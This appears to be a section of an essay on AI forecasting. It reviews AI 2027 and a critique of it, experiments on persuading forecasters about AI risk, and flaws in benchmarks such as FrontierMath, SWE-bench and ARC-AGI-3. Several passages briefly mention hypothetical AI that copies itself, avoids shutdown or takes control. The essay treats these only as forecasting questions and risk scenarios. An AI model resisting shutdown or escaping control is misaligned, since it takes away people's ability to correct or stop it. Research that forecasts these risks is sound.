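Kokotajlo's scenario is probably the best example of a long narrative that forecast AI successfully. In the month he published it, Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated how far scores on the MATH benchmark would rise within a year. Kokotajlo did not forecast MATH scores, so the forecasts can't be compared directly, but he clearly had a better sense of how much language models would change.

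It is harder to work out how much credit the method deserves. The story gives no probabilities for most of its claims, so it has no Brier score, and graders have to decide which sentences count as predictions and how literally to read them. People also remember the story because it did well. If fifty people each wrote a story with ten claims, and every claim had an even chance of coming true, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them got eight or more right by luck. Kokotajlo's successes were less likely than coin flips, since few people in 2021 were predicting export controls on AI chips, so luck is not a very good explanation. But one successful story can't show that writing stories is a good way to forecast.

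Todd's 2025 case for AGI by 2030 is a more conventional argument. Its central claim was that four sources of progress would all keep working until 2028: larger training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), more computation when answering, and software that turns models into agents. Todd judges that all four have worked so far. He also gave rough numbers for the end of 2026, and considers about three of them on track and three or four too slow. As with Cotra, the account of what would drive progress was more accurate than the numbers.

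### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. *AI 2027* came with five research appendices and the code for simulations, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

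The appendix on timelines forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods starts from METR's data, with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumes that the first doubling takes four and a half months. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose one and a half months. The simulation then calculates when AI reaches that horizon, adds a few months for costs to fall, and shortens the result to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

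The important assumption is how the doubling time changes. The forecasters gave roughly 40% to steady doubling and a similar probability to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time of T, n doublings then take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This cannot exceed 10T, or 45 months. The table shows what the two curves imply before any speedup from AI research, counting 167 working hours in a month.

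| From | To | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the faster curve this changes the date by only about eight months. The last row is based on an experiment by a Reddit user, who changed the starting horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds and still got a most likely date in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. METR's measurement of current AI therefore has surprisingly little effect on the faster curve, which depends almost entirely on the 10%.

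#### The critique and the reply

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who also found the error in LEAP's report, published a very long critique in June 2025. He objected that the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting point, and that the model included no uncertainty about the 10% and no data to support it. He also thought some of the reasons given were weak. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But a shrinking delay makes published results improve faster than the underlying models do, so this was a reason to expect slower growth.

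Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to drop that reason, promised to correct several other mistakes and unclear passages, and paid titotal $500. They kept faster-than-exponential growth. Their main argument is that people who can do a hundred-year project can probably do a thousand-year one, whereas going from one day to ten days requires new skills. They also argue that if AI ever becomes able to do any task that people can, however long, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it does not show that the bend had begun in 2025 or that 10% is the right number.

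They also disagreed about whether such a model was worth publishing. Lifland thought it was the least bad one available, and that guessing at an unmeasured factor was better than leaving it out. He admitted that he had probably unintentionally tuned some parameters to fit his existing beliefs. But the modelling had also changed the authors' views, and Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 largely because of it. An updated version gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the two forecasters, with about a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

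Later METR results have not settled the question. In May 2026, about 13 months after *AI 2027* came out, METR gave Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Starting from 15 minutes, steady doubling predicts 1.9 hours by then and the faster curve predicts 2.4, so both predictions were too low. But METR had changed its task suite, and a single horizon estimate can easily be off by more than the difference between the curves. The curves separate clearly only later, and by April 2028 steady doubling predicts 64 hours while the faster curve predicts about five working years.

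#### How the scenario has done so far

The authors graded their own predictions and estimated that the quantities they could measure in 2025 had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later update, which Todd cites, put overall progress at 70–90%. In the model's illustration of the scenario, superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, they would arrive around March 2028, and at 70–90%, between mid-2027 and early 2028. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario keeps accelerating.

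The scenario's progress was somewhat too fast on average, but it greatly underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, which is the quantity outsiders can check most easily. It put that figure at $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but notes that it described its authors' single most likely path, not their median. Because delays can be much longer than accelerations, the most likely date is earlier than the median, and no author had a median as early as 2027. Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace is therefore roughly what they should have expected. People who call the scenario a failure because superintelligence hasn't arrived on schedule are testing a forecast that its authors did not make.

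The percentages need independent checking. The authors chose which quantities to grade, how to turn each into a pace, and how to average them, and giving more weight to revenue would produce a higher figure. The quantities they can grade, such as benchmark scores and company income, are those closest to existing data, and a trend line could also have predicted them. The scenario's more unusual claims concern what happens after AI takes over most AI research, and in October 2026 people at the leading companies still set research priorities.

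## Experiments on what changes forecasters' minds

A few studies have measured whether arguments change forecasters' minds, and some surveys happened to be running when important new data arrived. But changing a forecast doesn't always improve it. In the AI Digest survey, for example, a plausible argument about hacking scores made some forecasts worse. We can tell whether a change was an improvement only once the outcome is known, and the most careful studies of persuasion cover events as late as 2100.

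### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly an experiment in whether argument changes forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams where superforecasters and domain experts could question each other. Prizes for helpful explanations gave them a reason to persuade. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to combine to produce a consensus.

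Experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI. The median expert finished with a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the convergence across the whole tournament as minimal. The rewards may have been least effective on these questions, because the organisers can find out within a year whether an explanation improved a forecast of next year's MATH score, but they can't check whether it improved a forecast about 2100.

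Several critics thought the discussion had been too shallow. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI progress hype, and was not ready to explain why he disagreed. Another participant noticed that team members commented less as the months passed. If these critics were right, a longer discussion between better-prepared people should have brought the two sides closer.

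### An adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

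The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who, in the earlier tournament, had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The researchers found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The researchers expected these participants to put the risk above 10%. Because the two groups were chosen from opposite ends of the debate, their medians don't show what forecasters or experts in general believe.

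Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The table shows the probability participants gave to AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for at least a million years.

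| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, and the concerned median was still more than 160 times the sceptical one. Some of this movement had causes other than argument. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news. Only one cited a fact of the kind that Grace calls modular, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the news without joining the debate, so it can't show how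 much the 80 hours contributed.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and their accounts of their opponents' views mostly matched what the opponents had written. But as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out, the sceptics' summary omitted one important argument from the concerned group, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics had themselves argued the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

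The groups were also closer on some other questions than in their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. They differed far more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

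#### How much one question can be worth

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers measured a crux's value by how much a person's expected score on the main question should improve if they learned the crux's answer.

Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who gives a 20% chance to an existential catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be found able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. Someone who believes a probability p expects a log loss of

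H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| What Alice knows | Her chance of this | Her estimate of the risk | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | | 20% | 0.500 |
| AI has these abilities | 35% | 28% | 0.593 |
| AI does not have them | 65% | 15.7% | 0.435 |

Weighting the last two rows by their probabilities gives an expected log loss of 0.490, so learning the answer reduces Alice's expected loss by 0.010. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce it by the full 0.500, which means this crux has about 2% of the value of perfect knowledge. A question has no value if she would give the same estimate whichever way it resolved.

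Even the best questions were worth only a small fraction of perfect knowledge. The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own estimates of the risk. It was worth 2.4% of perfect knowledge to the median member. The sceptics' best question, worth 1.2%, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. Both groups therefore expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. They may be deferring to those people, or they may assume that people whose judgement they trust would change their minds only for a good reason.

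Learning the answers to some popular questions would not have changed the median forecast in either group. One such question was whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030. Economic growth has some of the best data in this debate, but better data could make growth forecasts more accurate without bringing the two groups closer.

The question most likely to reduce the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, whose names they changed.

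| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

If we combine Blake's and Yael's odds into a 22% chance, the average gap after the question resolves is 21.7 points, one point smaller than now. The report gives a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently because it applies a 5.35% reduction, measured on a log scale, to the gap in percentage points.

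Even this one-point narrowing depends on whose odds are right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap doesn't shrink, because her two possible estimates average to her current one at those odds. If Blake's 15% is correct, the gap shrinks by 1.8 points. If evaluators do find the abilities, the two will disagree more. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which evaluators don't find them and Yael becomes less worried.

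These values are all people's predictions of how they will change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. Participants answered most of the crux questions in about ten minutes. When they spent about an hour on the question about dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median probability was 25%, compared with 40% in the quick version. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the participants' conditional forecasts and the code, so others can check the calculations or look for better cruxes.

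#### Whether the sceptics should have moved

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. One reader thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. No technology has ever caused human extinction, so a sceptic can point to history. A person who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which usually takes several steps.

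Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He wrote that if such an argument can't move people with excellent forecasting records even to 1 or 2%, it is probably not good enough to be an exception. This is a reasonable way to treat untestable arguments, but it assumes that superforecasters are good judges of AI, and in the earlier tournament they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did. The two sides' failure to persuade each other doesn't show which forecast is more accurate.

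### Showing people a single argument

AI Impacts ran a simpler experiment on members of the American public in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Respondents gave the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again.

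The polls used short arguments like those in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to take control. As an experimental control, AI Impacts also included an argument only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, which it introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity.

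In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average estimate, excluding responses to the control argument, rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If readers were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 100 people to 75 would occur about 6% of the time, so the split is only weak evidence that the arguments had any effect. The evidence is weaker still because respondents found the control argument the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

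Adding counterarguments seems to have reversed the result. Among 40 people who saw counterarguments listed under the main argument, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. But the people who saw counterarguments and those who didn't came from different polls, and AI Impacts came up with this explanation after seeing the surprising result.

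People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least. One reader suggested that people may have moved towards the number they had just read. The argument included expert estimates of extinction risk such as 5%, while respondents started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so moving towards the experts' figure would have lowered some people's estimates.

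AI Impacts calls this a "small and scrappy poll" and did not analyse it carefully or check it for errors. The respondents were not practised forecasters, they answered twice within minutes, and no group saw data instead of an argument. The poll is better evidence of how easily a survey can change people's answers than of how well arguments persuade people.

### When new data arrived

AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 had been open for about three weeks when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, which allows a comparison of answers before and after. Before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was below the 24% that OpenAI then reported for o3. Afterwards, the median was roughly 50%. The final score was 40.7%, so the earlier median was more than 16 points too low and the later one about 10 points too high.

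This is a rare case in which forecasters changed their forecasts and the outcome shows that the forecasts improved. The new score helped, even though Epoch AI later tested o3 and got a lower score. However, the new score also led people to overshoot.

Forecasts for RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research, were generally higher after the announcement too. The rise is harder to judge as an improvement, because the median for all respondents was already almost exactly right. AI Digest published before-and-after comparisons for only these two of its five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, o3's reported 71.7% did not count towards the record under the survey's rules, because AI Digest understood it to be the best of five attempts. A respondent who used it as a starting point might therefore have forecast too high a score.

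Different people answered before and after the announcement, so the comparison does not show whether any individual changed their mind. Several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts publicly, which may have drawn their followers to the survey or influenced their answers. The best scores on other benchmarks also rose in the same weeks, including on SWE-bench Verified, where the record went from 55% to 62% in December. These problems make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the median FrontierMath forecast more than doubled.

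#### The same people nine months later

The LEAP panel offers a better comparison, because many of its members answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, they forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

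| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels, without anyone organising a debate between them. The outcome superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. Individual answers moved in both directions, with about 15% of participants moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

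The Forecasting Research Institute didn't say what caused these changes. AI scores had risen a lot in those nine months, but members had also read arguments, news and other people's forecasts, so the shift can't be credited to data alone. It also isn't directly comparable with the failure to converge on extinction, because people can agree that AI will be as important as electricity and still disagree about whether it will cause human extinction. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave a date for AGI for the first time, so their median of 2050 can't show whether they now expect AGI sooner.

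Changes in forecasts are easier to interpret in individuals who publish regular updates than in groups. A group's average can move simply because different people answered, as FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out. The same piece finds that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They now track the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

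AI Futures Project improved both its model and the evidence it used before its next update. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters moved their dates only slightly earlier but felt somewhat more confident. New data can therefore be useful without changing anyone's median, if it justifies a narrower range. A study that measured only how far forecasts moved would miss this benefit. The milestone has not been reached, so it is too early to tell whether the forecasters' greater confidence reflects greater accuracy.

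### Comparing data and argument directly

None of these studies randomly gave some forecasters new data and others an argument. The closest comparison is the test of language models with and without search, which mixed data with other people's opinions.

A trial with people would need questions that resolve within about a year, presented to every group with the same wording and starting values. One random group could see a series of past scores, another a written argument with no new figures, and a third neither. A few hundred participants would probably be enough to show which material moved forecasts more. Showing which material improved forecasts would be harder, because that also requires many independent outcomes, and benchmark results are correlated. In a year of fast progress, anything that made people raise their forecasts would appear to help, even if it was irrelevant. The researchers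 would have to repeat the trial over several years, or include questions on which progress could easily fall short of expectations.

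## What benchmarks miss and existing data cannot settle

A forecast can be scored accurately only if the outcome was measured correctly. In 2026, audits found serious faults in three well-known benchmarks, and a fourth gave one model two very different scores on the same day. Forecasters who judged the pace of AI progress well could therefore have missed the published results by a wide margin.

### Faulty problems and leaked answers

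In a notice dated May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed or removed 42% of them. Epoch AI fixed 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, a separate set of 50 research-level problems, it fixed 12 and removed 7. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models kept roughly the same ranking, but all their scores rose.

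GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and about 75% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The first score equals 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. If GPT-5.5 got no credit on the faulty problems, it solved 17 of roughly 30 sound ones, and the same success rate would give it 55–59% on the corrected set. So the correction probably explains at least half of the rise. Different test settings could explain some of the rest, because OpenAI ran the first test and Epoch AI ran the second.

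Anyone who predicted in May that GPT-5.5's score would stay the same would therefore have been about 40 points too low, although the model had not changed. Because 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems in the old version were faulty, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only 62% on that tier. A forecaster who saw scores level off there could easily have concluded that AI had stopped improving at mathematics.

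Smaller changes can also distort a trend. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could use on each problem tenfold, because models were increasingly hitting it, and retested only a selection of recent, strong models. A line through all the old scores may therefore be too steep, because it compares early models tested under the lower limit with later ones tested under the higher limit.

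#### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified takes real problems from public software projects and uses automatic tests to check a model's solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Many tests rejected correct solutions because they required details the problem never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for features the problem did not describe. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three although the problem described only one.

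If a model could not pass any of those 82 problems, its highest possible score would be 83.6%. This ceiling matters a lot when interpreting trends. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looks like a slowdown. The table shows this rise in log-odds, first using the raw scores and then with each score divided by 83.6%.

| Assumed ceiling | 74.9% in log-odds | 80.9% in log-odds | Rise |
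|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| 83.6% | 2.15 | 3.40 | 1.25 |

With the lower ceiling, progress over those six months looks more than three times as fast. To reach the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88%, a system would have had to pass at least 22 of the faulty problems.

But models can pass some of these tests because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter that its description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three other models on each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

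The faulty tests lower scores and the leaked answers raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The faulty tests stay the same from year to year, while each new model may have trained on more of the answers, so leaked answers can make a trend steeper without any improvement in programming ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own test software in February 2026, which could also make scores jump.

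OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Top scores on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents and a researcher marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%.

The record of 80.3% is higher than it could be if every broken problem were impossible. Some broken problems have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all the problems. Another 24.7% have other faults, and if all of those were impossible, scores could not exceed about 75%. Models must have passed some of them by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Nobody can tell from the published score whether the true figure should be higher or lower.

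### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a system has to work out each game's rules and goal. It scores better if it needs few actions compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one *harness* (the software around a model, also called a scaffold) and 99.9% with another.

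With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores at different reasoning effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
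| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the whole range of reasoning settings. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed old messages. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move.

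According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the rise on the same harness was about 55 points, not 92.

Suppose that in July someone had forecast a record of exactly 60% for September. If the question settles on the Standard harness, the forecast's CRPS is 0.027, far better than the 0.10 for a flat forecast from 0% to 100%. If it settles on the Provider Adapter, the forecast's CRPS is 0.399, worse than the flat forecast's 0.332. The question may not have specified which one applies.

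Both harnesses have a reasonable purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, while OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people get in its products. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but its argument is good if the aim is to forecast what AI will do in actual use. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels, so forecasters can specify in advance which one they are predicting.

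ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, even with a score of 99.9%. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much real work has neither.

### More code, but not much more software

In software development, for example, researchers have measured what happens after AI helps with a task. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It combines their public activity with records of their AI use, and compares developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who did not.

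The number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. The gains were smaller for measures closer to the finished product. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports 20% more releases and 741% more lines of code, so the exact numbers may depend on the version of the study or the tools it counts. In four app marketplaces, the study found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

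Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. Let C be the amount of coding, H the amount of human work, and a the weight on coding:

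output = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 0.25 means ρ is −3. Suppose coding and human work have equal weight, and human work stays the same.

| Increase in coding | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 40% | 14% |
| 140% | 23% |
| 180% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

The equal weights are made up, and the study's model may differ, but the result is close to the measured rise in releases. In this example, better coding tools would add almost nothing after the first few improvements, however fast their benchmark scores rose. Output could grow further only if people did more of the other work or AI took it over.

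The study doesn't show that the gap will last. Autonomous agents are new, and some projects started with them may not have reached a release yet. Developers who adopt new tools may also differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't account for. A release can be a small correction or a new product, so counting releases misses changes in quality.

Forecasters also can't assume that real effects will lag behind benchmark scores. The AI Digest respondents were fairly accurate on several benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies later earned. Customers can pay for faster coding long before it leads to more finished software, so each effect needs its own data series.

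### Erdil's case for reasoning from first principles

Some of the most important tasks have no useful data series yet because AI can't do them at all. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that forecasting progress on these tasks requires theory. He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method where AI already has minimal competence. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he thinks people who only extend current trends will greatly underestimate its effects.

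Erdil supports this with examples of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could take over tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning, which lets a system learn from examples, soon removed that limit. Economists later described AI as a cheap source of predictions, but AI then began to write and draw as well. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, some of the abilities people now care about most.

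Erdil's most detailed example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. In it, about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, and automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, so AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks. The cost of each affected task would fall by about 15%, which raises productivity on it by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a productivity gain of about 0.8% over ten years (Acemoglu's own figure was 0.7%). Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of today's language models. But the estimate holds the 20% fixed, and the result changes greatly if AI learns to do other kinds of work.

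These examples are good evidence against treating AI's current limits as permanent, but weaker evidence against using trend data, because none of the forecasts extended a measured series of AI performance. Frey and Osborne reasoned from what a computer program was, and Acemoglu multiplied estimates from a single period. When Ho, Denain and colleagues extrapolated their combined benchmark scale from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, their forecast for the next year was only slightly too low. New methods can bring surprising abilities without changing the overall trend much.

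Erdil's argument is stronger for completely new abilities. If AI scores 0% on a task for five years, a straight line fitted to those scores stays at 0% forever, and log-odds don't help because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. METR's lack of very long tasks makes it similarly hard to predict when AI will manage a project lasting months.

#### What his argument predicts

Erdil starts from the human brain rather than extrapolating, since the brain shows that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. Like Cotra, he estimates that the brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in roughly 30 years of life. AI developers already have this much computation and, for most tasks, at least as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

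Evolution found one, and Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper limit on the computation needed for a similar search. He estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations on AI so far, and expects this total to grow a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten, by 2030. He treats each power of ten between the current total and the limit as equally likely to be enough. Starting from 10³⁰, this gives

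3 ÷ (45 − 30) = 20%.

He halves this because the model may be wrong, which leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

Changing the limits does not affect the answer much. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 16% before the halving, and lowering the upper limit to 10⁴¹ gives 27%. The assumption of an even spread matters more. Someone who thinks that no search below 10³⁵ operations could succeed would put the chance at zero, and no measurement shows who is right. As with Biological Anchors, the result depends largely on a judgement about how to use a few facts about brains and computers.

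The forecast is also hard to score, because Erdil gives a minimum and does not say how to decide whether an AI has reached human level. If his answer were exactly 10% and a sceptic's were 1%, human-level AI by 2030 would favor Erdil by ten to one. If it did not arrive, which is the more likely outcome, the result would favor the sceptic by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one, and we would learn very little about Erdil's method.

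Erdil also expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than people have and where human brains have no specially efficient algorithm. Evolution has had a long time to improve seeing and moving, but much less time to improve scientific reasoning, so he expects AI to automate science relatively early. A 2023 study, by contrast, treated the need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models.

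Progress in mathematics since then fits this view, but AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when Erdil wrote, so extrapolating the trend gave the same prediction. A fair test needs measurements of the tasks he expects to come later, and he notes that robotics and remote office work lacked good benchmarks. Researchers could write tests for both before AI does well on them, record what Erdil's method and a simple trend each predict, and wait. This would take years, but it would show whether his reasoning predicts anything that existing scores do not.

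### Would automated AI research accelerate itself?

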